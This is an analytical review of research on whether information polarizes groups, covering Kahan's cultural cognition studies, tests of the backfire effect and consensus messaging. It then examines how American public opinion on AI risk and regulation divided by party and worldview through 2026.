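Suppose two groups rate their concern about a hazard from 0 to 100, then both read a report with evidence that the hazard is serious. The table shows four ways they might respond.

| Response to the report | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before reading) | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Nobody moves | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Parallel updating | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| Same direction, unequal amounts | 80 | 43 | 37 |
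| Backfire in the second group | 75 | 35 | 40 |

The gap persists in the first two cases, although under parallel updating the report persuades both groups. It widens in the last two, which count as polarization. Backfire, also called backlash, means a group moves against the information it receives. This happens only in the last row, so an experiment can find polarization without finding backfire.

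A balanced text contains arguments in both directions, so it can drive two groups apart even when both respond to each argument in the expected direction. Suppose a paragraph on benefits raises approval of a technology by 6 points among individualists and 3 among communitarians, while a paragraph on risks lowers it by 3 and 6. If the effects add up, individualists finish 3 points higher than they began and communitarians 3 points lower. Kahan's nanotechnology result could have arisen this way, so experiments with one-sided messages can't refute it directly.

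### Kahan's evidence on climate change

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reports a January 2010 survey in which 1,540 American adults rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also answered eight questions on basic science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and 14 on numeracy, the ability to use numbers. The paper found that people who understood more science were not more worried about climate change, as they should have been if others were calm because they didn't understand it. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, less concerned people answered 12.6 of the 22 questions correctly on average, and more concerned people 12.3.

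Worldview mattered far more than scores on the science and number questions. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The two groups therefore disagreed most among people with high scores, who were best equipped to understand the evidence.

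This became one of the group's best-known findings, but the extra disagreement was small. If the worldview scales are standardized, the regression implies that typical members of the two groups differ by about 4.7 points when their test scores are one standard deviation below average, and by about 5.6 points when they are one standard deviation above. Worldview and test scores together explained 30% of the variation in concern, and allowing the effect of worldview to depend on test scores raised this to 31%.

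The survey also covered nuclear power, with different results. People with higher scores worried less about it whatever their worldview, but concern fell about twice as steeply among hierarchical individualists, so the gap between the two groups widened.

Nobody in this survey received any information, so it can't show that learning science drives people apart. People who know more science may also follow politics more closely and hear more from their own side. Kahan and colleagues preferred the explanation that skilled reasoners are better at finding grounds for their group's position, but wrote that it needed experimental testing.

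Kahan, Peters and two co-authors ran such a test in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), showing 1,111 Americans a small table of results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The largest number makes the cream look effective, but 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users. In a political version, similar numbers described crime in cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when the correct answer suited their politics than when it did not. For less numerate people, the difference was 25 points.

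Two later teams tested whether numeracy makes this bias worse. Persson and colleagues committed to their analysis before collecting the data and did not find the larger bias among numerate people (*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, 2021). Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand also found no link in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023). People may still misread numbers they dislike, but there is now little reason to think that the ability to reason makes this bias worse, which weakens Kahan's preferred explanation of the climate survey.

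In another of the group's experiments, *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman asked about 1,500 Americans whether a fictional scientist was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. He had excellent credentials, including membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Some participants read an extract from his book that presented a risk as high, and others read a version that presented it as low. When he described climate change as an established danger, a typical hierarchical individualist was more than 70 percentage points less likely than a typical egalitarian communitarian to accept him as an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, the gap reversed, and the egalitarian communitarian was more than 50 points less likely to accept him. Differences over nuclear waste were smaller.

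The result suggests one way a consensus message might fail. If people mainly count scientists who agree with them as experts, each group can sincerely believe that experts are on its side. But participants judged one scientist at a time, and the experiment did not include a report that nearly all scientists in a field agree. Such a report is harder to dismiss by doubting one scientist's competence.

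### The two-channel experiment

Kahan's group thought that people receive scientific information through two channels, one for the facts and one for what those facts seem to imply about people like themselves. If so, a communicator might reduce conflict by pairing unwelcome evidence with a welcome meaning. *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England.

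Everyone evaluated the same article, adapted from real studies, on how slowly carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere. Beforehand, each person read one of three news stories. In the first, scientists called for stricter limits on emissions. In the second, they called for investment in geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate with technology, for example by making clouds reflect more sunlight. The third was about traffic lights. The researchers expected the geoengineering story to appeal to hierarchical individualists because it presented climate change as a problem for human ingenuity and industry to solve.

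Hierarchical individualists who had read about geoengineering rated the climate study 0.17 higher than those who had read about emission limits, on a scale where one unit is about one standard deviation. Among egalitarian communitarians, those who had read about geoengineering rated it 0.20 lower. The gap between the two cultural groups was therefore 0.37 narrower among people who had read about geoengineering, with a standard error of about 0.11, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

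But the geoengineering story left the groups about as far apart as the traffic-light story did. It avoided the extra division that the emissions story caused, mainly in the United States, without reducing the division that already existed. The gap in concern about climate change itself also did not differ significantly between the stories. More than half of the narrowing came from egalitarian communitarians giving less credit to the same evidence. A communicator who wants the public to learn what the evidence shows would count that as a loss, but Kahan's group counted it as a success because they wanted people to consider evidence without hostility, whatever they concluded.

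Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the experiment rested on a false premise because the geoengineering story did not reflect what scientists thought. An honest campaign can pair a problem with a solution that suits its audience's values only if experts consider that solution promising.

### The search for backfire

Fear of backfire spread mainly through a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which conservatives who read a correction stating that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) tested for backfire on 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants. Wood and Porter chose divisive issues where backfire seemed most likely, but no correction caused it.

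Wood and Porter's participants showed some bias. The researchers told Poynter (2016) that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side. They also said they did not want to discard decades of research on motivated reasoning, in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion distorts how people treat evidence. Their results include movement in the same direction by unequal amounts, one of the patterns in the earlier table.

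In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) ran three experiments comparing supporters and opponents of a policy. They asked people for their opinions first, then randomly chose what each person would see.

The first, with 2,122 Americans, took place in June 2016, about ten days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. Some participants saw graphs indicating that gun control reduces deaths and assaults, some saw graphs indicating the opposite, and some saw neither. The graphs favoring gun control had almost no effect. The graphs against it reduced support for stricter laws by 7 percentage points among supporters and by 3 among opponents, though only the drop among supporters was clearly different from zero. So, if anything, people responded more to evidence that challenged their views.

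In the second experiment, 1,170 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, watched two videos about the minimum wage. Two videos in favor of an increase raised opponents' preferred wage by $0.60 an hour and supporters' by $1.40. Two videos against an increase lowered opponents' preferred wage by $0.70 and supporters' by $1.70.

The third experiment was a redesign of the 1979 death penalty study, with comparison groups and direct questions about people's opinions. Guess and Coppock gave 683 people with firm and consistent views two reports each, in various combinations of favorable, unfavorable and inconclusive findings. Compared with two unfavorable reports, two favorable ones made both supporters and opponents about one point more confident on a seven-point scale that the death penalty reduces crime. Support for the penalty itself also rose in both groups,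 but by less (0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents).

Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates had the expected sign and 11 were statistically significant. The estimates are not fully independent, because each experiment's eight estimates come from the same participants. Guess and Coppock also acknowledge that averages can hide a minority who react badly. Still, the results are strong evidence that backfire is not the usual response to unwelcome information.

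There are exceptions. Nyhan and colleagues found in 2014 that correcting a vaccine myth made people who were already wary of vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and Nyhan and Reifler found the same for the flu vaccine a year later. Guess and Coppock also cite an experiment by Zhou (2016) in which some messages about climate change had the opposite of their intended effect on Republicans.

### What happened when people saw both sides

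Some people in the second and third experiments saw one item for each side, which is the closest parallel to Kahan's balanced text. Guess and Coppock did not focus on this group, but their regressions show how the mixed evidence affected it. The comparison group watched two neutral videos in the minimum wage experiment and read two inconclusive reports in the death penalty experiment.

| Question | Effect on opponents | Effect on supporters | Change in the gap | Standard error of that change |
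|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred minimum wage | +$0.60 | +$0.49 | −$0.11 | $0.35 |
| Raising the minimum wage (1 to 7) | −0.34 | −0.07 | +0.27 | 0.30 |
| Support for the death penalty (1 to 7) | +0.06 | +0.19 | +0.13 | 0.19 |
| Belief that the death penalty reduces crime (1 to 7) | +0.30 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.24 |

None of the changes in the gap is distinguishable from zero. In 2006, Kahan's balanced text widened the gap between individualists and communitarians by about 0.3 standard deviations. Three of the four results here are precise enough to rule out an effect that large, one of them only barely.

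The exception is the question about raising the minimum wage. Without statistical controls, the mixed videos made opponents 0.70 points less favorable and left supporters' views unchanged. The gap between them widened by about twice the standard error of the change in the gap. Answers to both minimum wage questions were also significantly more spread out after one of the mixed pairs than after the neutral videos. Only 93 people saw the neutral videos, so these results are at most a hint of polarization, but researchers have tested balanced messages far less thoroughly than one-sided ones.

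### Parallel updating and its limits

Coppock's book-length draft, *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), draws on 23 survey experiments to argue that people from different groups respond to persuasive information in the same direction and by about the same amount. A typical article, advertisement or summary of research moves opinion by around five percentage points, and between a third and a half of that effect remains after ten days. Coppock argues that theories such as cultural cognition confuse disliking a message with being unmoved by it.

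Effects described as "about the same amount" can differ considerably between groups. In Coppock's opening example, people read a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, argued for a flat income tax. Among 860 people from Mechanical Turk, the article raised support on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Coppock presents this as clear evidence of parallel persuasion, since both parties moved toward Paul's position. But Republicans supported the tax more to begin with, so the article also widened the gap between the parties by 0.59 points (standard error about 0.25), which is polarization without backfire by the definition used here.

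Coppock sets aside group cues, meaning information about which groups hold which position. These cues can push people in opposite directions. News that congressional Republicans support a bill, for example, usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less. Paul's article contained a group cue because it identified him as a Republican, and that may explain some of the difference between the parties.

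The exclusion matters for any campaign outside a laboratory because real arguments rarely come without a source. The fictional experts in Kahan's 2007 experiment were group cues attached to arguments, so his messenger results are compatible with Coppock's evidence. People can learn from an argument in much the same way while reacting very differently to who is making it.

### How correct reasoning can produce divergence

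Even real polarization does not prove that anyone reasoned badly. Suppose a test result is four times as likely if a technology is dangerous as if it is safe. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, a reader should multiply the odds of danger by four. A reader who began at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, moves to 4 to 1, or 80%. A reader who began at 10%, or 1 to 9, moves to 4 to 9, or 31%. The gap between them grows from 40 to 49 percentage points, although both gave the result the same weight. A second, independent result of the same strength would move them to 94% and 64% and cut the gap to 30 points.

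Two people can even start with the same estimate and move in opposite directions. Ana and Ben both see a 50% chance that a new material is dangerous, and its manufacturer announces that it is safe. Ana thinks companies are fairly honest about safety, so she puts the chance of this announcement at 0.9 if the material is safe and 0.3 if it is dangerous. Ben thinks companies advertise safety mainly when they have something to hide, so he puts the chances at 0.4 and 0.8. Ana's estimate of the danger falls to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. Ben's rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and they disagree because their prior beliefs about companies differ.

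Guess and Coppock point out that Bayesian reasoning can produce almost any pattern, including backlash, if people differ in what they think a piece of evidence indicates. The nanotechnology result fits Ana and Ben's case well, because individualists and communitarians began with similar opinions of the technology and probably held different beliefs about industry.

The study of who counts as an expert has the same ambiguity. Someone with good reason to think that the planet is warming can reasonably suspect that a scientist who doubts it is less competent than his credentials suggest. Kahan answers that people should judge the quality of evidence by standards independent of the conclusion they favor, because otherwise they have no way to discover that they are wrong. This is a sound objection to dismissing contrary evidence entirely, but a weaker one to discounting it, since enough contrary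 evidence would still change the minds of people who only discount it.

To show motivated reasoning, researchers have to separate what people want to believe from what they already believe. Kahan's numeracy experiment came closer to doing this than most experiments, because the correct reading of a table doesn't depend on the reader's other beliefs. But people may have checked the arithmetic more carefully when the obvious answer surprised them, and what surprises people depends on what they already believe.

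### The quarrel over consensus messages

The psychologist Sander van der Linden and three colleagues proposed in 2015 that knowing how much scientists agree is a "gateway" to other beliefs about climate change. They told some Americans that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that humans are causing climate change. People who saw this message raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points more than people who did not. The researchers argued that this correction then leads people to accept that climate change is real, worry about it and support action.

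In *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017), Kahan reanalyzed the data and pointed out that people who had seen the message did not differ significantly from the comparison group in their own beliefs about climate change or their support for action. He argued that the original paper's statistical model, which linked these answers to one another, hid the lack of a direct effect.

Kahan's theory implied that news of a scientific consensus would make polarization worse. In their reply, *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, van der Linden and colleagues (2017) wrote that this prediction "by and large, has failed".

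Larger tests have supported part of each argument. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. A single consensus message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and moved their own factual beliefs by 0.12.

Većkalov and colleagues found much the same in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), with 10,527 participants. The consensus message improved estimates of scientists' agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. It strengthened beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and worry by 0.05, and had no direct effect on support for public action. An effect of 0.10 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Kahan was therefore right that the message mostly changes people's estimates of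 what scientists think.

He was wrong about polarization, at least for messages of this kind. In the 27-country study, the message worked better among people on the political right and among those who distrusted climate scientists. These people started with lower estimates of the consensus, so they had more to correct.

Other kinds of message have not done much better with climate change. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, and the best of them strengthened belief in climate change by 2.3 percentage points. The effects varied with people's initial beliefs.

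A consensus message can have larger practical effects when the public badly misjudges what experts think and the decision is personal. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) found that about 90% of Czech doctors trusted the vaccines, while most of the public thought only half did. Telling people the true figure raised vaccination by about four percentage points, and the difference lasted at least nine months. Communicators could report near-unanimous agreement among experts on the vaccines and on climate change, but they cannot do so for AI catastrophe.

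Kahan also argued that a question about what scientists think measures whether people know the scientific position, while a question about their own belief often measures which side they are on. Using a test designed to separate the two, he found that people with different values largely agreed about what scientists have learned about climate change. On his account, a consensus message corrects people's view of what scientists think, which was never the source of the conflict. The small effects on personal belief fit this argument, but the argument is hard to reconcile with his 2011 paper, which treated disagreement over what experts think as an important part of the problem.

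### Criticism of the theory itself

Van der Linden had already questioned the theory's foundations in *A Conceptual Critique of the Cultural Cognition Thesis* (2016). He argued that the theory is a proposal about why groups with opposing politics disagree over a particular set of scientific issues, and not really a theory of culture or cognition.

This criticism has some force because several statements in the worldview questionnaire are themselves political. People's answers to them will predict their views on regulating carbon emissions even if culture, in any wider sense, doesn't affect those views.

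The group's climate survey provides a partial reply. Its average hierarchical individualist was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican, and its average egalitarian communitarian was a slightly liberal independent who leaned Democratic. Yet Kahan and colleagues found that these moderates differed more over climate change than party and ideology alone would predict for conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats. The scales therefore capture something that party labels miss, but they may simply be a more detailed measure of political values.

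The two-channel experiment weakens the objection that the theory describes only American politics. Worldview also divided English participants over climate change, though less than it divided Americans.

The consensus trials are especially valuable because cultural cognition can explain so many outcomes after the fact. Kahan had predicted that consensus messages would not bring people together, and his critics could test that prediction.

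### When divergence is likely

Messages that show which side each group takes are the best-documented cause of divergence. Party cues regularly increase disagreement between Republicans and Democrats, and in Kahan's vaccine experiment, people with different worldviews disagreed most when the experts took the sides that people expected. A factual message also becomes more divisive as people come to associate it with one group.

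Strong personal commitment may have a similar effect. *Oneness and Climate Reasoning Bias* (2026) predicts that people resist a message about climate policy most when it criticizes a political identity central to their sense of self, but notes that few researchers have tested this. If the prediction holds, large samples could show parallel updating on average while a committed minority hardens its views, and that minority is likely to be prominent in public debate.

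Guess and Coppock speculate that evidence might also drive people apart where opposing sides routinely insult each other, because each side would distrust whatever the other offered. Their participants read or watched the material alone. The gun control experiment took place during a bitter national argument and found no backfire, but it did not place anyone in a confrontation.

It is still unclear whether balanced texts on unfamiliar subjects drive people apart. The nanotechnology experiments and the HPV vaccine study suggest that they can, when people's background beliefs lead them to weigh the two sides differently. The experiments with mixed evidence on the minimum wage and the death penalty mostly did not find this, but people already had opinions on those subjects, and the experiments compared supporters with opponents instead of people with different worldviews.

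People are also likely to diverge when they receive different information, even if none of them is biased. Suppose every message moves everyone five points in the direction it argues for. If one group hears a warning and the other hears a reassurance, they end up ten points further apart, although both would have responded identically to either message. Most of the effect would fade within weeks, but repeating the messages could maintain it. Coppock thinks unequal exposure and group cues are together the main reason Americans disagree so much while responding so similarly in experiments. It is uncertain how unequal exposure is. Guess and Coppock cite research showing that partisan Facebook users prefer news that fits their views but still read a good deal from the other side, and that many people avoid political news altogether.

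## How opinion on AI divides by worldview and party, to late 2026

By the summer of 2026, three-quarters of American adults had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In 2010, three-quarters had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Politicians and business leaders were also arguing publicly about AI, so people had far more chance to learn which side others like them took. Yet Republicans and Democrats were almost equally worried about AI in general. They disagreed more about how fast it was developing and whether the government had done enough to regulate it. The evidence on worldview, rather than party, is older and only partly fits the predictions for nanotechnology.

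### Worldview and ideology before ChatGPT

For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues adapted Kahan's questions on individualism and egalitarianism for two surveys in April and May 2021, about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One survey covered 3,524 US adults, and the other covered 425 people finishing a graduate course in AI, most of whom already worked in computing. Participants reported whether they expected AI to benefit them and society, and how much they supported using it, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it.

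Individualists were more favorable to using AI, as Kahan's theory predicts. Egalitarians were too, although the theory predicts that they will distrust new industrial technologies. The researchers suggest that egalitarians may have thought automated systems could weaken unfair hierarchies, but did not test this.

Conservatives were less keen than liberals on using AI, but also less keen on government regulation of it. However, they supported predictive policing and autonomous weapons more than liberals did. Both uses strengthen the police or the military, which fits the broader idea that people judge a technology by the social order it seems to serve.

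The researchers' model explained 20% of the variation in support for regulation when it included the effect of values on people's answers, up from 8% without it. But only two of the four values were worldviews. The others were aversion to risk and skepticism of technology, which the survey measured with statements such as "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies". People who agree with that statement will usually be wary of AI too, so worldview alone probably explains much less.

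The students in the AI course were more egalitarian, less individualist and more liberal than the public. They are not the senior figures who usually speak for the field, but if leading AI researchers resemble them, hierarchical individualists will see few experts who share their outlook. That would matter for expert-baseline messaging.

Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, studied political ideology instead of worldview, using participants from online labor and research panels. In the first of their five studies, 400 people rated how comfortable they would be relying on AI. More socially conservative people were less comfortable with it for medical diagnosis, for driving cars and in general. These links were weak, as conservatism by itself explained 1% to 4% of the variation. The participants had just read that AI might become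 more intelligent than humans and hurt them, yet conservatism did not significantly predict how risky they thought it was to rely on AI in general.

The second study asked 417 people how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks. More conservative participants trusted AI slightly less with tasks that had serious consequences, but not with tasks such as recommending a film. In the third study, of 502 people, more conservative participants saw more risk in AI that drives a car but not in AI that recommends music.

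The last two studies tested whether arguments based on conservative values would make conservatives more favorable to AI in health care. The fourth study compared the argument that AI would reduce infections with the argument that it would make access to care fairer. Conservatives responded about equally to both. The gap between conservatives and liberals was smaller after the infection argument, but only because liberals were less supportive. The fifth study included only conservatives, and appeals to purity, tradition and patriotism worked no better than appeals to fairness and care. Kahan's group had also struggled to find a frame that would reassure people about nanotechnology.

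The earlier prediction that individualists and hierarchists would doubt the risks held only in part. Individualists favored AI, and conservatives resisted regulating it. But egalitarians also favored AI, and conservatives, who tend to be more hierarchical, were more averse to it than liberals. One likely reason is that these surveys asked about giving machines the work of drivers and doctors, not about factory pollution. Someone can dislike both that change and government regulation. Conservatives had also worried more than liberals about synthetic biology, even though businesses would sell its products.

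Neither team compared hierarchical individualists with egalitarian communitarians, the contrast at the center of Kahan's experiments. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analyzed the two scales separately, and Castelo and Ward did not use them. More recently, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) found in *Trust, experience, and innovation* that Americans' concern about AI varied with their trust in science, whether they preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation, their gender, and their experience with chatbots.

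### How the parties differed in 2025 and 2026

The parties were closest on general worry. In a June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 adults, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life (Pew Research Center, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The Democratic share had risen from 46% in 2023, according to Mahoning Matters. Democrats had been the less worried party in earlier years, according to Tech Brew (2025). In Pew's latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

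Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison report, conclude that AI "is not a polarized issue". The report was published in June 2026 and is based on an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. On a five-point scale of AI's risk to society, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose one of the two highest levels. The report's table shows that 76% of each party expected at least some benefit to society. Its text gives 84% for Republicans, which would put them well ahead of Democrats and fits the conclusion less well. The parties differed more on federal funding for AI research, which 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans favored.

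The parties differed more on the speed and regulation of AI. In late September 2026, 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In June and July 2026, the Annenberg researchers asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, how they expected AI to affect the country over the next ten years, and what they thought of data centers near their homes.

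YouGov asked more broadly how concerned people were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. The table compares answers by party, first on general worry, then on policy, and then on catastrophe.

| Answer | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI is risky for society (top two of five levels) | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 |
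| AI will affect the US negatively over ten years | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Opposed to new data centers in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 69% | 54% | 15 |
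| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov | 46% | 37% | 9 |

Chance could easily explain the gaps of one to five points, but not those of 15 and 22 points. Even on speed and regulation, most Republicans gave the same answer as most Democrats.

Kahan's 2014 survey provides a rough benchmark for these gaps. For a two-answer question and two parties of equal size, the correlation with party is the gap divided by 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the average of the two parties' shares. For the speed of AI, this is 0.22 ÷ (2 × √(0.65 × 0.35)), or 0.23. Kahan's correlation of 0.65 for global warming used finer scales, which produce larger correlations. If those scales followed a bell curve, splitting each in the middle would reduce 0.65 to about 0.45, and the largest correlation for nanotechnology to about 0.07. By this estimate, party divided Americans about half as strongly over the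 speed of AI as over global warming in 2014, and much more strongly than over nanotechnology. Party hardly divided them on general worry about AI. The calculation leaves out independents, which makes every AI gap look somewhat stronger.

### Why regulation divides the parties more than worry

Part of the gap over regulation probably reflects who was in power. Saying that the government had done too little also meant criticizing the Trump administration, which Democrats had other reasons to do. In March 2025, two months into Donald Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The pattern was reversed for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted, as Tech Brew reported. People's answers clearly depended on who would do the regulating. But O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found conservatives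 less supportive of regulation in 2021, when Joe Biden was president, so the gap does not depend entirely on which party governs.

Left–right ideology also seems to matter less to people's preferences about governing AI than how dangerous they think AI is. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two statistical models of these preferences, with 14,239 observations. The coefficients for high perceived risk were 0.63 and 0.53, compared with 0.09 and 0.17 for being on the left and close to zero for being on the right. Ideology may affect how much risk people see, in which case these models understate its influence.

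Question wording affects how united the public appears. More than 60% of each party agreed in a 2026 Ipsos poll that AI development should slow down, according to The Verge's *AI backlash is coming for elections*. When AP-NORC let people answer that the pace was about right, only 54% of Republicans said it was too quick. Mentioning a rival country does not necessarily split the parties. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. This included majorities of every group, although Republicans and conservatives were more willing than others to push ahead.

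Similar caution applies to polls about whether Washington should stop states from passing their own AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative-leaning group, found overwhelming opposition in both parties in three surveys in 2025, and its headline for one reported a margin of three to one. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens a plain question in the spring of 2026, 31% were in favor, 40% were against and 30% were unsure. The same people had much clearer views on regulation in general, with nearly half wanting much more of it and another 27% wanting somewhat more. Many people evidently wanted rules without being sure who should make them.

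### Belief in AI catastrophe

There is little evidence on how the parties differ over AI catastrophe itself. The nine-point gap on YouGov's question suggests that Democrats worry somewhat more, but respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Surveys that name AI show that many people believe it could end the human race. YouGov found that concern about this grew during 2025. In *The Argument*'s poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

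The combination is odd if the 27% meant their answer literally. Some may have agreed with a frightening statement without thinking much about it, and others may have believed it but seen nothing politicians could do. In either case, the belief had little to do with how most people chose a candidate, so parties had little incentive to compete over it.

AP-NORC asked about government priorities, which is closer to the policy issue. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. The parties differed more over how much priority to give the environment and competition with other countries. This suggests that keeping control of AI was a shared aim in late 2026, but it was easy to agree with because the question did not mention what people might have to give up or whether it would require a slowdown.

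### Whether the gap is growing

The two Annenberg surveys of 2026 used the same questions, and 1,241 people took part in both, so comparing the results tests whether the parties moved apart in the roughly four months between them.

| Answer | Democrats, Feb.–March | Republicans, Feb.–March | Democrats, June–July | Republicans, June–July | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 80% | 58% | −2 |
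| Opposed to local data centers | 57% | 39% | 69% | 54% | −3 |
| AI will affect the US negatively | 45% | 38% | 41% | 36% | −2 |

All three gaps shrank slightly, by amounts that chance could explain. Opposition to data centers rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, which looks like parallel updating. Nobody controlled what people heard during those months, so the two groups may have responded to different news. Still, if the subject had been quickly becoming partisan, their opinions should not have moved so similarly.

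Individual opinions were also far from settled. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64 for the expected effect of AI and 0.55 for data centers. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same relative positions. Many people could therefore still move toward their party's position if it became clearer. Four months is also too short to rule out a slow change.

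Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) are more worried about a partisan conflict in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. They asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would gain and lose from AI, and grouped them statistically by their pattern of answers. A significant portion of the public expected AI to harm consumers and to replace workers rather than make them more productive. Beliefs about who would gain and lose predicted whether people preferred policies that delay job losses or help workers adapt. These beliefs already divided voters along party lines, and the researchers conclude that politicians could easily exploit the divisions.

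That conclusion is compatible with Eom and colleagues' finding that the parties see similar risks, because two people can be equally worried about AI but disagree about whom it will hurt and what to do about it. The Annenberg survey also supports the conclusion, since 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to affect jobs negatively. But Borwein and colleagues studied economic beliefs, not AI catastrophe, and a single survey can't show that a division is growing. Magistro, one of the researchers, has since won a grant to track Americans' beliefs about AI at work over two years, which could provide evidence of whether the division is growing (Magistro 2026, *Mapping the Mindsets*).

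### Canada and Europe

*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and reports systematic differences in how the two groups think AI will affect firms, consumers and workers. Where leaders and voters start from different beliefs, voters may be slower to adopt their party's position on AI.

In Europe, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) examined attitudes to the European Union's rules. People seemed to judge whether existing rules went far enough, and partisan cues alone did not explain their support for regulation. But views on regulation were more closely tied to politics among people who saw AI mainly as a risk than among those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Persuading people that AI is dangerous might therefore also make their views more political, although the study compared different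 people at one time rather than tracking changes in their views.

### What leaders have been telling people

Kahan's messenger experiment suggested that people partly judge an argument by the values of whoever makes it, so it matters which leaders speak about AI as well as what they argue. Trump gave the clearest party cue. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. Meanwhile, the heads of companies building the most advanced systems were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

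Warnings from company heads are unusual because they seem to go against the speakers' commercial interests. Individualists might reasonably trust a warning from successful businesspeople more than one from a regulator. Egalitarians might reasonably suspect the same businesspeople of advertising how powerful their products are, or of wanting rules that would burden smaller competitors.

Some people who warn about AI come from opposite ends of American politics. Shroff's *Bipartisan Backlash Against AI Intensifies as Job Displacement Fears Grow* describes an unlikely coalition that includes Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Trump. Both argue that AI threatens working people. Bannon also signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than humans until scientists broadly agreed that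 it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Other signatories included Susan Rice, who served under Presidents Obama and Biden; the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

Campaign money did not divide simply by party either. In August 2025, AI investors and executives announced Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates of both parties who favored light regulation. Public First, a rival group founded by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one, planned to support candidates of both parties who favored stronger safeguards. The groups' advertisements would have shown voters that wealthy donors disagreed about AI, but not which party took which side.

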